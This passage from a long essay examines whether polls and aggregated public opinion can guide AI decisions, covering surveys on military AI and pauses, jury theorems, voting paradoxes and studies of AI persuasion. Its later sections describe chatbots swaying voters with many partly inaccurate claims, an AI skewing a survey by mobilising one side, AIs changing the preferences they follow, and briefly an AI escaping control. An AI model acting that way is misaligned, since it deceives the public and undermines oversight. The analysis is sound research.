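In each poll, more people chose the answer closer to Anthropic's position than the one closer to the Pentagon's. But nearly a quarter of voters wanted a compromise when Change Research offered one, and almost a third of ARI's sample had no answer.

When a Change Research poll question named Hegseth, Democrats sided with Anthropic by 78% to 4%, while Republicans sided with Hegseth by 62% to 14%. Change Research nevertheless described support for Anthropic as holding across party lines. Less than two weeks earlier, 43% of Republicans in the ITIF poll had said that companies should be allowed to restrict uses of their AI. Hegseth's name may have been an elite cue, but the two polls also differed in wording and in whom they interviewed, and the Pentagon had acted against Anthropic in between. A proper test would have included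 Hegseth's name in the question for a random half of the same sample.

Sponsors of AI polls have reasons to care how the questions are designed. ITIF's *Polling as Propaganda* (2026) criticized an AI survey by Blue Rose Research, mainly for its question design, and pointed out that the survey was meant to find messages that increase support for Democrats. ITIF has its own views on AI policy, so its polls deserve the same scrutiny.

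### Military AI in nine countries

The most detailed international evidence comes from *Beyond Killer Robots* (Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch, 2026). In January 2026, the polling firm Ipsos surveyed 1,000 people for the study in each of nine countries: China, Finland, France, Germany, Italy, Spain, Taiwan, the United Kingdom and the United States. Respondents rated how appropriate they found six military uses of AI, from 1 (not at all) to 7 (completely). Three uses, such as finding safe evacuation routes, did not involve lethal force. The other three were identifying targets for air strikes, suggesting attacks during combat, and operating a defence system that detects and destroys enemy units without human intervention.

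In every country, support was lowest for the fully autonomous system, and lower for lethal uses than for non-lethal ones. Only about 5% of the variation in support was between countries, so opinions varied far more among people in the same country than average opinion varied from country to country.

This resistance was weaker than the American polls might suggest. Britain was the only country where the average rating for the autonomous system, 3.89, fell below the middle of the scale. In the ITIF poll, only 21% of Americans favoured developing and deploying AI-controlled weapons. An average rating can't be compared directly with a percentage of respondents, but the wording probably mattered too. Ipsos described a defence system destroying enemy units, which sounds more acceptable than a weapon that chooses whom to kill.

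Support for military AI depended most on whether people thought AI was good for society in general. Among otherwise similar people, each additional point on a seven-point scale of AI's benefits went with 0.45 of a point more support across the six uses. An additional point of hawkishness, meaning willingness to use military force, went with only 0.17 of a point more.

Moral opposition to machines making life-and-death decisions had almost no connection with support for the six uses combined. It clearly lowered support for the fully autonomous system, but even then, belief in AI's benefits predicted support about four times as strongly. Contrary to what the researchers expected, people who saw greater risks from AI were slightly more supportive of its military use. The researchers suggest that some people may think their country can't risk leaving a dangerous technology to rivals, which would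 fit Gallup's result about other nations developing autonomous weapons first.

If these links are causal, repeated useful or disappointing experiences with a chatbot could change someone's view of AI in air strikes even if they learned nothing about air strikes. But a single survey can't establish causation or show whether opinions last. Ipsos also finished the survey before the Iran war, in which the United States reportedly used AI to help select targets, and left out countries at war, such as Ukraine.

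### The same people, four months apart

Two American surveys in 2026 tracked opinions over time by interviewing mostly the same people. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) covers both surveys, the first from February and March and the second from June and July. 1,241 people took part in both.

| Opinion | February–March | June–July |
|---|---|---|
| The government has done too little to regulate AI | 65% | 68% |
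| The same, among Republicans | 53% | 58% |
| AI will have a negative effect on the country over ten years | 42% | 39% |
| Opposed to new data centres in their area | 49% | 61% |
| The same, among Republicans | 39% | 54% |

Across the whole public, the changes in opinion on regulation and on AI's overall effect were small enough that they could be due to chance. Opposition to data centres, the buildings that house the computers AI runs on, rose by 12 points. It rose by a similar amount among the people interviewed twice, so a change in who was surveyed doesn't explain the rise.

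Steady totals can hide people moving in opposite directions, so Annenberg compared each person's two answers. The correlation, where 1 is a perfect match, was 0.64 for AI's expected effect on the country and 0.55 for data centres. Many people therefore changed their answer, if only from "somewhat" to "very". But the correlation was only 0.66 for how often people said they had used AI in the past month, which is a question about behaviour rather than opinion.

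A longer series of polls also shows gradual change. Bloomberg Government's *More Than Half of US Says AI Likely to Harm Them* (2026) reports that 55% of Americans told Quinnipiac in March 2026 that AI would do more harm than good in their daily lives, up 11 points since April 2025. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) put the figure at 53% in September, despite new warnings about AI agents acting out of control. By comparison, support for the Iraq war rose 20 points in less than two months.

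That comparison tends to make opinions about AI look more stable than opinions about war, because the public had not yet faced an AI decision as urgent as an invasion. Also, none of the Iran polls followed the same people through the war. The evidence supports the narrower conclusion that Americans' general views of AI were fairly stable through an eventful few months.

### Cues from parties

Party leaders gave voters few signals about AI in its early years. In *How New Issues Become Polarized*, Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff (2026) surveyed 129 state legislators and studied AI laws passed between 2019 and 2022. They found broad support from both parties, partly because nobody had settled which party's issue AI was. Cooperation became harder as lobbying grew more organised and legislators began debating stronger regulation.

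Voters still don't clearly favor either party on AI. In September 2026, 39% trusted neither to handle it well, according to Labow (2026), in *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*. But party loyalty already affects some answers. Pew Research Center's *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP* (2026) reports that in 2024, when Joe Biden was president, 70% of Republicans and 54% of Democrats had little or no confidence that the government could regulate AI effectively. In February 2026, with Trump in office, the shares were 61% of Republicans and 74% of Democrats. People seem to have judged whoever was in power as much as the government's ability to regulate AI.

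Trump has had less success in changing his voters' minds about the technology itself. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports that he opposed slowing AI development because he feared China would gain an advantage. Yet 54% of Republicans in Labow's poll thought AI was developing too fast. *Trump's AI Force, and the hoax claim that fails* (Stan, 2026) reports that he also called the backlash against AI a Democratic hoax, in the same week that a poll found that 47% of Republicans opposed data centres.

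Support for AI may depend on how close people are to its consequences. In a CNBC poll quoted in Political Wire's *Trump AI Data Center Push Faces Voter Backlash* (2026), 55% of supporters of Trump's MAGA movement wanted companies to keep developing advanced AI while Congress works on regulations, and 27% preferred a pause. But when asked about a data centre within ten miles of their home, 29% would support it and 40% would oppose it. People can imagine a nearby data centre affecting them personally, as they can with a military draft.

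The best test of party cues would be to tell random groups of people that different parties back the same AI policy, as Guisinger and Saunders did with experts and an airstrike on Iran. No such experiment on AI policy appears to have been published. *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue* (Battiston, Boffa and colleagues, 2026) comes closest. It showed some of its 11,418 participants in the United States, Germany and Italy an invented political statement about AI and automation, with no party named. Among people who read no statement, 64% wanted politicians to intervene. A pessimistic statement about jobs raised that share by 6.7 percentage points, and an optimistic one lowered it by 2.6.

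Those effects are smaller than many of the party effects in experiments on war, but that may be because the statements had no party labels. The statements also tended to bring people's opinions closer together. People who started out optimistic about AI responded more to the pessimistic statement, while pessimists responded more to the optimistic one. If the statements had carried a party's name, each group might have had a reason to reject the one that challenged its view.

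In the experiment, about 43% said they intended to sign a petition about AI, but only around 3% signed one when given the link. Many people may hold their opinions about AI policy only weakly, which would make it easier for a party to claim the issue later. If Zaller's account of opinion applies to AI, the opinions of the best-informed Republicans and Democrats should diverge first as their leaders take clearer positions.

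### Pauses, bans and "strong public buy-in"

In a 2025 statement, the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for safeguards on AI, called for a ban on developing superintelligence, meaning AI that would far outperform people at most mental tasks. The ban would last until scientists broadly agree that superintelligence can be built safely and controllably, and until there is "strong public buy-in". More than 71,000 people have signed the statement.

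The text doesn't define that phrase. Polls on stopping AI development give very different results depending on which other answers people can choose. Two of the polls below come from campaigners. The Future of Life Institute published *Americans want regulation or prohibition of superhuman AI*, and the AI Policy Institute, which favours regulation, published *The AI Safety Majority* (2026). The polling firm Verasight reports its results in *A temporary pause on more powerful AI systems has broad support*.

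| Poll | What people were asked | Support for stopping |
|---|---|---|
| Verasight, summer 2025 | Temporary pause on AI that can outperform humans at most tasks, until stronger regulations exist | 67% |
| Future of Life Institute, 2025 | Immediate pause on advanced AI until it is proven safe | 64% |
| AI Policy Institute, June 2026 | Ban on systems more powerful than today's, or no regulation | 63% |
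| AI Policy Institute, June 2026 | The same ban, or mandatory safety standards | 21% |
| Quinnipiac, September 2026 | Four options, including stopping until safety can be evaluated and slowing down | 30%, with another 47% for slowing down |

The AI Policy Institute asked the same 1,007 likely voters both of its questions on the same two days. Most preferred a ban to no rules, and most preferred safety standards to a ban. Those answers are consistent, but it would be a mistake to report 63% support for a ban without mentioning that standards were more popular.

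The 66% of voters who chose standards accepted further development under certain rules, which is not the same as accepting superintelligence. In the same survey, 82% said companies should not build AI smarter than humans until they can show that it can be controlled. A government eager to build superintelligence could still cite the 66% as evidence of public support.

The statement's organisers also have an interest in how public buy-in is measured. The institute's press release, *Prominent scientists, faith leaders, policymakers and artists call for a prohibition* (Hardin, 2026), cites a poll as evidence that buy-in is lacking. That may well be true, since only 5% in the institute's survey wanted advanced AI developed as quickly as possible. But for the buy-in condition to settle a real dispute, someone other than the campaigners or the companies would have to choose the poll question. They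 would also have to decide which countries' publics count, because a superintelligent system built in California could affect people in every country.

Fear of falling behind has not yet led most voters to favor rapid AI development. In a Fox News poll reported by Balara (2025), eight in ten voters favored developing AI carefully to manage its risks, while two in ten favored moving quickly to stay ahead of countries like China. The poll did not also ask the question without mentioning China, so it can't show how much the rivalry affected people's answers.

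### Which AI decisions resemble a decision to go to war

Suppose that next year the president announces that China is six months from building superintelligence, and that American companies must abandon a pause to get there first. Ruth, the imaginary Republican whom pollsters asked about Iraq and Iran, can't check the claim, and few people outside the intelligence agencies and AI companies could. She might have only days to form a view before the government acts. If she supports the president, her answer will be as hard to interpret as the one she gave when he bombed Iran.

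Decisions about an AI race, an emergency pause or military use have the features that made war polls unreliable. They can be urgent and unfamiliar, and the people who hold the information often want a particular answer. The public may also have fewer chances to correct an early mistake about AI. Returning soldiers and journalists at the front can tell the public how a war is going, but a company can keep a model's abilities secret until it releases the model. If a superintelligent system escaped human control, the public might become better informed too late to correct the mistake.

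Consulting the public about AI is in one respect easier than consulting it about war. A government planning a surprise attack has reason to avoid a public debate, whereas pollsters have been asking about pausing AI development for more than a year without an emergency. Their results provide a baseline for judging any sudden rally in opinion.

Preferences about everyday rules for a chatbot are likely to be better informed than preferences about a distant war. People can read a chatbot's answers and judge whether it should take sides on a universal basic income, or how it should respond to someone who hints at suicide. In Annenberg's summer survey, about 79% of Americans had used AI in the past month. Party leaders rarely take a position on these rules. A developer can change a bad rule within weeks, and mistakes usually do less harm than in war.

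There is still little evidence that opinions about AI are stable, because the consultations by Anthropic and OpenAI did not report whether the same people would make the same judgments months later. Experience with AI also doesn't reveal every harm. For example, a user may not notice if a chatbot is changing their views.

An everyday rule can also become a partisan issue. Anthropic's limits on Claude were terms in a contract that few voters had heard of. Within about two weeks of Hegseth's ultimatum, a poll that named him found Republicans and Democrats on opposite sides. A developer who asked the public about those limits in March instead of January would have been measuring opinions of Trump's defence secretary as well as of a company's rules.

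## Does adding up many answers cancel their errors?

People give pollsters poor answers when they follow a leader, misread a question or believe a false report. Defenders of consulting the public often argue that individual mistakes matter less in a crowd, because some people err one way and some the other. A theorem that the French philosopher Condorcet published in 1785 supports this argument, but only if people make their mistakes independently.

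### Condorcet's jury theorem

Condorcet considered a choice between two options, one of which is correct, such as a jury's choice between guilty and innocent. He assumed that every voter has the same chance of being right, above 50%. He also assumed that voters are independent, meaning that one voter being right doesn't change the chance that another is. Under these assumptions, a majority is more likely to be right than any single voter, and its chance of being right approaches 100% as the group grows.

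Estlund (1994), in *Opinion Leaders, Independence, and Condorcet's Jury Theorem*, considers three voters who are each right two times in three. All three are right 8 times in 27, and exactly two are right 12 times in 27. The majority is therefore right 20 times in 27, or 74% of the time, compared with 67% for each voter alone. The gain comes from cases where two voters who are right outvote one who is wrong.

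The majority of a large group can be right almost every time even if each voter is only slightly better than a coin toss. If 1,001 independent voters are each right 55% of the time, about 551 of them will be right on average. Chance rarely moves that number by more than about 30, and a wrong majority would require a drop of about 50, so the majority is right more than 99.9% of the time.

Under Condorcet's assumptions, a majority as large and as wrong as the American one on Iraq's nuclear weapons in 2002 would almost never occur, so at least one of those assumptions must have failed. If war polls met all of them, an AI could treat a clear majority on a question of fact as near proof.

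### When people share a source

Suppose 30% of a large electorate adopt one leader's view on a question of fact, much as many Americans did with Bush and Trump. The leader is right 60% of the time. Each of the other voters judges independently and is right 55% of the time.

The independent voters who are right make up 38.5% of the electorate (55% of 70%). If the leader is right, the followers raise the correct vote to 68.5%. If the leader is wrong, the correct vote stays at 38.5% and the majority is wrong. The majority is therefore right about 60% of the time, whether a thousand people vote or a hundred million.

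A much smaller following can have the same effect. In *Bridging Dependence* (Karge, 2026), a large majority is reliable whatever the leader says only if the share of followers stays below *d*/(1 + *d*), where *d* is a person's chance of being right minus their chance of being wrong. For people who are right 55% of the time, *d* is 0.10, so a leader followed by just over 9% of the electorate can decide the result. For people who are right 70% of the time, the limit is about 29%.

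People can also make the same mistakes without following anyone. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) points out that a secret ballot stops voters from influencing one another's votes but doesn't make their errors independent, because they may have seen the same evidence. Suppose the evidence about a foreign weapons programme is misleading a quarter of the time. Each person is right 60% of the time when the evidence is good and 40% when it is misleading, or 55% overall. The majority in a very large group will be right about 75% of the time, because it will almost always be right when the evidence is good and almost always wrong when the evidence is misleading.

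Once everyone has seen the same misleading report, their remaining mistakes may well be independent. But each person is now more likely to be wrong than right, so Condorcet's theorem implies that a larger group is more likely to get the answer wrong.

### How many independent answers a poll is worth

*Correlated errors* are mistakes that many people share because they have a common source, so averaging does not remove them. Statisticians measure how closely two people's errors go together with a correlation, *r*, which is 0 if the errors are independent and 1 if the two people are always right or wrong together. If every pair of people in a poll has the same correlation, then

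*n* answers are worth *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*) independent answers.

Variance measures how much a result varies by chance. Averaging *n* independent answers divides it by *n*. If each pair of errors has a positive correlation *r*, the variance of the average is 1 + (*n* − 1)*r* times as large as it would be without the correlation, so the poll is only as precise as one with *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*) independent answers.

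A correlation of 0.05 sounds negligible. Among people who are wrong 45% of the time, it means that learning that one person is wrong raises the chance that another is wrong from 45% to just under 48%. Yet it limits a poll of any size to the value of 20 independent answers:

| People polled | Margin of error | Independent answers the poll is worth if *r* = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | ±10 points | 16.8 |
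| 1,000 | ±3 points | 19.6 |
| 10,000 | ±1 point | just under 20 |
| 1,000,000 | ±0.1 point | just under 20 |

The margin of error shrinks as a poll grows because it measures only how far the people polled might differ from the whole public, not how far the public might be from the truth. Interviewing every adult in the country before the invasion of Iraq would have removed the margin of error, but the false belief that Saddam Hussein had helped the September 11 terrorists would have been just as common.

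The value of 0.05 is only an illustration. To estimate *r* for opinion about wars, researchers would need many factual questions whose answers later became known. In the example with one leader, Karge's formulas give a correlation of about 0.09, so the whole electorate is equivalent to about 11 independent voters.

Even that figure is slightly too high. Eleven independent voters with this electorate's average accuracy, 56.5%, would produce a correct majority 67% of the time, but the electorate's majority is right only 60% of the time. *Majority Correctness in Social Networks* (Braha and de Aguiar, 2026) explains in its review of earlier work that groups with the same correlation between pairs of people can differ in how often their majorities are right. The formula shows how little a bigger poll adds, but predicting the majority's accuracy also requires knowing why people make the same mistakes.

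### Better leaders, rival leaders and local gossip

Estlund argues that following a leader need not make a vote less reliable, because it can make each voter more accurate without correlating their errors. In his main example, the leader is right 80% of the time, and two voters each agree with the leader 60% of the time. Each voter is right 60% of the time, and both are right 36% of the time, the rate we would expect if their errors were independent (60% of 60%). In a comparison case where the voters don't follow the leader, each is right only 55% of the time.

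This example proves that deference and independence can coexist, but it is unusual. The two voters always agree when the leader is wrong, and they disagree more often than chance would predict when the leader is right. People who simply copy a leader some of the time don't behave like this, and in Karge's model their errors are correlated unless the leader is always right or always wrong.

A good leader is still better than a bad one. If the leader in the earlier example were right 90% of the time, the majority would be too, but the same voters would have been right almost every time if they had all judged independently. *Are good leaders truly good*, a discussion paper from the University of Tokyo, concludes that reliable leaders may be bad for a crowd's judgment. That conclusion depends on people having plenty of independent information to use instead, and few voters had any about Iraqi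 laboratories.

Competition between leaders offers more protection. Suppose two leaders each lead 15% of the electorate, and each is right 60% of the time, independently of the other. If either leader is right, at least 53.5% of the electorate votes correctly. The majority is wrong only when both leaders are wrong, which happens 16% of the time, so it is right 84% of the time instead of 60%.

If the two leaders always take opposite sides, their followers' votes cancel out and the independent voters decide the result, almost always correctly. But this works only if the two followings are similar in size. If one leader has 20% of the electorate and the other has 10%, the majority is wrong whenever the more popular leader is wrong. In early 2003, Democratic leaders did little to oppose the Iraq war, so Americans were closer to having a single leader than they were in 2026. That may be one reason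 they judged the war with Iran better than the war in Iraq, though their experience of Iraq and dislike of Trump could also explain it.

Voters also influence one another. In a model by Braha and de Aguiar, voters have no information of their own, and a few leaders never change their minds. For example, three leaders might back the correct option and two the wrong one. Voters repeatedly consult a leader or another voter, then copy or reject that person's view. If this leaves individual voters right more than half the time, a majority is more likely to be right than one voter picked at random. But the majority can still be right less often than if voters had listened only to the leaders.

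In the simulations, networks dominated by a few well-connected people produced stronger correlations and less accurate majorities than networks in which people mostly consulted their neighbours. The simulated voters never exchange reasons or evidence, so the results are a better guide to the spread of slogans than to serious discussion.

Local influence does less damage because it doesn't reach everyone. Suppose each of a million people has errors that correlate at 0.5 with those of 50 acquaintances and are independent of everyone else's. The average correlation across all pairs is tiny, and the million answers are still worth about 38,000 independent ones. Braha and de Aguiar cite a proof by the economist Marcus Pivato that large electorates can remain reliable if the average correlation between voters' errors becomes small enough as the electorate grows. Errors spread by gossip among friends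 can meet that condition, but errors spread by a president's televised address to the whole country are much less likely to.

Dietrich and Spiekermann (2012) replace Condorcet's assumptions with more realistic ones and reach the more modest conclusion that large crowds are "fallible but better than small groups". Their result supports asking a thousand people instead of ten, but it gives an AI no reason to treat the crowd's answer as certain.

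### Facts and values

Condorcet's theorem applies only when one option is correct regardless of how people vote, as with the question of whether Iraq was close to having nuclear weapons. There may be no such correct answer to whether removing Hussein was worth the lives lost. If 60% of people say it was and 40% say it wasn't, it's possible that neither group is mistaken, in which case there is no error for averaging to remove.

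Philosophers disagree about whether moral questions have correct answers. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that a jury theorem doesn't require moral truths independent of human beings. It could also apply if a society's existing standards settled the answer before the vote. But people who disagree about a war often disagree about those standards too, including how much a foreign civilian's life should count.

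Support for a war often combines a forecast with a value judgment, as the research on casualty tolerance suggested. Averaging people's forecasts of how long a war will last might produce a more accurate forecast, and later events could show whether it did. Averaging their answers about how many deaths the war's goal would justify would describe what they value, but it wouldn't show that they were right.

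In a related argument, each voter judges only which option is better for them. Under assumptions much like Condorcet's, a majority vote can then reliably find the option that benefits most of the voters, even if nobody is thinking about the common good. Voters don't have to judge whether a war is right, but the result leaves out people who have no vote, such as the residents of the city being bombed. It also doesn't account for how much each voter benefits.

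### Arrow's theorem and dishonest votes

We also can't fix the errors by finding an ideal rule for combining the answers, because no perfect voting rule exists for three or more options. Stanford's *Aggregation*, a textbook chapter on combining preferences, uses two famous results to explain why.

*Arrow's theorem* concerns rules that turn any set of individual rankings into one collective ranking. With three or more options, no rule can meet all of these conditions:

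- If everyone prefers one option to another, the collective ranking does too.
- The collective order of two options depends only on how people rank those two against each other.
- No single person's ranking always decides the result.

The Borda count breaks the condition about pairs, which is why removing talks from the list made strikes beat sanctions in the earlier example with 100 people. This isn't necessarily a flaw, because the count also reflects how far apart people rank two options, which may be worth knowing.

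The *Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem* shows that a person can sometimes get a result they prefer by misreporting their ranking. It applies to any rule that always picks a single winner, as long as at least three options could win and no one person always decides. In the example with 100 people, sanctions beat strikes by 140 points to 120 because the 60 supporters of strikes honestly ranked sanctions second. If 21 of them had falsely ranked sanctions last, sanctions would have fallen to 119 points and strikes would have won.

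Both problems can disappear when the options run from least to most force and everyone prefers options closer to their own favourite. A rule can then pick the middle person's favourite, and nobody gains by lying. For those 100 people, that rule would choose strikes. But some of the 23 voters in the first section preferred both talks and a strike to sanctions, which lie between them, so that group doesn't meet the condition.

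Most war polls avoid both theorems by offering only two options. They can still miss how much each person cares about the result.

### How much people care

In the earlier poll of 1,000 people, 600 supported a war and 400 opposed it, including the 50 who would have to fight. If the war brings each supporter a benefit of 1, and does harm of 20 to each soldier and 1 to each of the other 350 opponents, the total is 600 − 1,000 − 350, a loss of 750. The poll doesn't show this loss because it only measures how many people support the war.

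*Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) examines how much benefit people can lose when an AI learns from choices that don't directly record how much they care. The paper measures this loss as *distortion*, the worst-case ratio of the best average benefit an AI could have achieved to the average benefit it achieves. A distortion of 2 means that people could get only half the possible benefit.

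Their proof uses a small minority with a lot at stake and a large majority that barely cares. Suppose a fifth of the public would gain 1 from sanctions and nothing from strikes, while the rest would gain 0.1 from strikes and nothing from sanctions. People with more at stake choose more consistently, so in this example those who favour sanctions pick them 99% of the time, while those who favour strikes pick them 62% of the time. Each option therefore wins almost exactly half of the comparisons, although sanctions would bring an average benefit of 0.2 and strikes only 0.08.

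If many other options were in the same position as strikes, the comparisons wouldn't show which option was the valuable one. Gölz and colleagues prove that when choices are as consistent as these and each person makes one comparison, no method can guarantee more than about 40% of the best possible average benefit, however many comparisons of this kind it uses.

Some methods still do better than others. Training an AI to give answers that people prefer to any rival at least half the time achieves the best possible worst-case guarantee. Ordinary preference learning has a weaker guarantee, and its losses can be much greater if training has to keep the AI close to its earlier behaviour and people mostly compare answers that the AI would rarely give. The usual loss may be smaller than in these worst cases. The calculations also assume that one person's benefit can be compared with another's.

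Besides asking each person for a second comparison, developers could record how long people take to choose, which Halpern and colleagues say can reveal how much they care. Someone would still have to make the moral decision of whether a more even result is better when the total benefit is the same. For example, one policy might give everyone a benefit of 2, while another gives half the public 3 and the other half 1.

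### A perfect rule with poor answers

Even if a rule gave nobody a reason to lie and measured exactly how much each person cared, its result would still depend on people's mistaken beliefs. Arrow's least controversial condition is that a group should prefer whatever everyone in it prefers. If everyone preferred an invasion to peace because of the same false report, any rule that met this condition would rank invasion above peace.

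A rule for adding up answers could correct some shared errors if its designers knew where the errors came from. In the example with one leader, a rule that ignored the 30% who follow the leader would give the right answer almost every time. But a follower's yes looks the same as anyone else's. Gallup had to ask Bush's supporters for their reasons to tell them apart, because no way of adding up the original answers could have done so.

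Giving more weight to strong preferences could even make the errors worse. Someone who wrongly believed that Hussein was about to build a nuclear bomb had good reason to feel strongly about stopping him, so that mistake would have counted for more.

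## What happens when an AI can change the preferences it is meant to follow?

An AI that follows public opinion gives power to anyone who can change that opinion. In 2003, Bush tried to persuade Americans to support invading Iraq, but he still had to give the order. If an AI bound to follow the majority had been in charge, persuading people would have been enough to start the war. The persuader could be a president, a lobby group or a hostile government. It could also be the AI itself, since many people already discuss politics with chatbots.

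The economist Joseph Schumpeter saw a similar weakness in democracy. In *The Classical Doctrine of Democracy*, a chapter of a 1942 book, he attacked the eighteenth-century idea that the people have a will of their own about the common good and elect representatives to carry it out. He argued that politicians and interest groups largely manufacture the popular will, much as advertisers create demand for a product. If he was right, an AI that followed the popular will would mostly be following whoever had shaped that will.

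The usual reply is that democracy depends on persuasion, as Argyle points out in *Political persuasion by artificial intelligence*. Seth Baum calls it "a feature, not a bug", because people don't start with fixed moral views and need open debate to work them out. A senator who changed minds in 2003 by pointing out that inspectors had found no weapons would have made the polls a better guide. So an opinion isn't a worse guide just because someone influenced it. But an AI could talk to each citizen in private and then report what the citizens want, whereas a senator speaks in public, where opponents can answer, and doesn't count the votes.

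### Ways to rig the result

Baum counts as manipulation any action that changes the collective result to suit the person who takes it, which includes honest argument. He sorts manipulations by whether they affect standing, measurement or aggregation, and by whether they happen while people are designing the system or once it is in use. The table applies his categories to war and to AI:

| What someone manipulates | Example from war or conquest | Example from AI |
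|---|---|---|
| Standing, in design | The Nazis barred Jews from voting on the annexation of Austria in 1938 | A developer consults only people likely to share its views |
| Standing, in use | An army drives out a region's people before a vote on its future | Someone makes millions of copies of an AI that has a vote |
| Measurement, in design | The Nazis printed a larger circle for "yes" on the 1938 ballot | A developer asks loaded questions or leaves out an option |
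| Measurement, in use | A government spreads a false report about an enemy's weapons | A chatbot persuades the people whose views it will record |
| Aggregation, in design | A government draws districts so that a minority can approve a war | A developer tries several voting rules and keeps the one whose winner it likes |

Only the Austrian examples describe a particular event, and it took place after German troops had marched in. Baum reproduces the ballot as an example of a sham vote that makes a government appear to have consent.

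If 25 voters live in five equal districts, nine supporters of a war (36% of the voters) can win three of the districts by three votes to two. Baum lists no way to manipulate aggregation while a system is in use, because he treats hacking the count as a change to the system's design.

A developer could also manipulate the result without doing anything that looks unfair, because outsiders can inspect the voting rule but not the motive for choosing it. The winner among the 23 voters depended on the rule, so a developer who wanted talks could choose the Borda count and give respectable reasons for it. Baum warns that designers could "select an ethically defensible option for an ethically indefensible reason".

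In one of Baum's scenarios, a country builds an extremely powerful AI that follows the values of everyone alive, while a rival country spends its money on weapons. The rival then kills the first country's people, and the AI follows the values of the survivors. Baum thinks a state might consider this strategy only if the AI were powerful enough to justify the risk. But past killings already have a similar effect. Indigenous peoples would make up a much larger share of the population of the Americas if not for genocide, so a system that counts only people alive today gives their values less weight than they would otherwise have had.

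### Can the public set the rules for influencing it?

Baum concludes that AI developers need a standard for telling good influence from bad, and that deriving it from the public's collective values would be circular, as would letting the public decide who counts. The campaign for women's suffrage and a disinformation campaign can both change the result of a vote, and counting the votes doesn't show which influence was legitimate.

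But Baum's paper suggests a partial solution. One of his tests is whether an existing democratic process supports or opposes the influence. Killing opponents to change the result fails this test wherever voters or their representatives have outlawed murder. Similarly, Americans could vote this year on whether an AI may argue for a war while polling them about it, and apply the rule to next year's polls. This reasoning isn't circular, because nothing the AI says next year can change this year's vote.

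Baum's conclusion is therefore too strong if it covers every standard, but it holds for the earliest one. Someone had to decide who could vote this year, and someone may have manipulated that vote too. The test also doesn't help in a dictatorship, where no democratic process made the laws. If an AI had gradually won people over, they might vote to lift the restriction on it. This year's public would object, and counting votes can't settle whether its view or the later public's should prevail.

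### How far AI can change people's minds

Two large studies published in December 2025 measured how much a conversation with an AI changes political opinions. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), published in Science, covered 76,977 British adults, 19 language models and 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100, discussed it with a model that was trying to persuade them, and rated it again. The conversations lasted nine minutes on average and typically moved opinion about nine points towards the position the model argued for, compared with a group that had no persuasive conversation.

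The researchers estimate that the most persuasive combination of model, instructions and training would move opinion by 16 points on a scale of agreement, and by about 26 among people who disagreed at first. A 16-point shift doesn't mean 16% of people changed sides. A month after people talked to GPT-4o, one of the models, between 36% and 42% of the effect remained.

Models persuaded people mainly by giving them a lot of information. Telling a model to focus on facts and evidence worked better than telling it to use stories or moral appeals, and tailoring its arguments to the individual added less than a point. Fact-checking rated 81% of the models' claims accurate. But in the most persuasive combinations, models made about 22 claims per conversation and 30% were inaccurate, compared with 16% in the average combination.

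The false claims seem to have been a by-product of making so many claims, since telling a model to invent information didn't make it significantly more persuasive. Arguments built on accurate claims can also mislead by leaving things out, as David Rand, a senior author of both studies, notes in *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters* (Waldron, 2026).

The other study, by Lin and colleagues in Nature, tested whether chatbots could change people's views of election candidates. *AI chatbots can persuade voters* (Vargiu and Nai, 2025) reports that more than 2,300 Americans discussed the 2024 election with a chatbot that favoured either Trump or Kamala Harris. Support for the chatbot's candidate rose by two to three points on a 100-point scale, and about a third of that increase lasted a month. According to Waldron, the shift was about 10 points among opposition voters in Canada and Poland.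 In all three countries, chatbots arguing for right-leaning candidates made more inaccurate claims than those arguing for left-leaning ones.

The American result suggests that a chatbot has less effect when people already know the subject well, as most voters knew Trump by 2024. In Massachusetts, Lin and colleagues found an effect of more than 10 points on views of a ballot proposal to legalise psychedelic drugs. A war that has just begun is probably more like the ballot proposal, since few people have a settled view of it. But neither study measured how far a chatbot could change support for a new war.

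### Experts, petitions and the passing of time

A chatbot's influence matters less if a good human speaker would have the same effect. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with several groups of people competing for cash prizes. The debaters among them had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition and were paid to research the issues beforehand.

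| Persuader | Change in agreement, on a 100-point scale |
|---|---|
| Ordinary people recruited online | 4.7 |
| Professional fundraisers | 6.9 |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 |
| Elite debaters after practising against the AI | 9.7 |
| AI | about 14 |

The AI's advantage came from speed. It wrote almost 300 words per reply with hardly any delay, while debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers limited the AI to human speed and length, it did no better than the coached debaters. Participants were also poor at spotting false claims, which were about as persuasive as true ones.

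When the researchers contacted participants again in September 2026, typically ten months after their conversations, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was too small to detect. That is reassuring for decisions the public can revisit, but less so for a vote on whether to invade another country, because the country may send troops before opinion drifts back.

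An AI can also change a result without changing anyone's mind. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) asked 14,779 British adults to consider signing real petitions on subjects such as nuclear disarmament. In the second of two experiments, talking to a persuasive AI raised the share who signed by 19.7 percentage points. The versions of the AI that changed opinions most did not produce the most signatures. Signatures came mainly from people who already supported the cause, while opinions changed mainly among people who had not supported it.

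This matters for any optional consultation. Suppose 520 people oppose a war and 480 support it, and half of each group answers a survey. The result is 260 against and 240 in favour. If an AI encourages only the supporters to take part and 60% of them do, the result becomes 260 against and 288 in favour. The survey now shows a majority for war, even though everyone answered honestly and nobody changed their mind.

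These experiments probably overstate what a chatbot could do in ordinary life, because the participants were paid, whereas someone who dislikes politics can normally just close the chat. Hackenburg and colleagues also point out that even if both sides of a dispute can use the best models, the companies that build the models can decide which positions they will argue for.

### Which version of a person should the AI follow?

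In the persuasion experiments, researchers told the AI which side to take. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) examines whether training could lead an AI to influence people without being told to. Training usually treats people's preferences as fixed. If the AI can change them, it could satisfy people by making them want something easier to provide.

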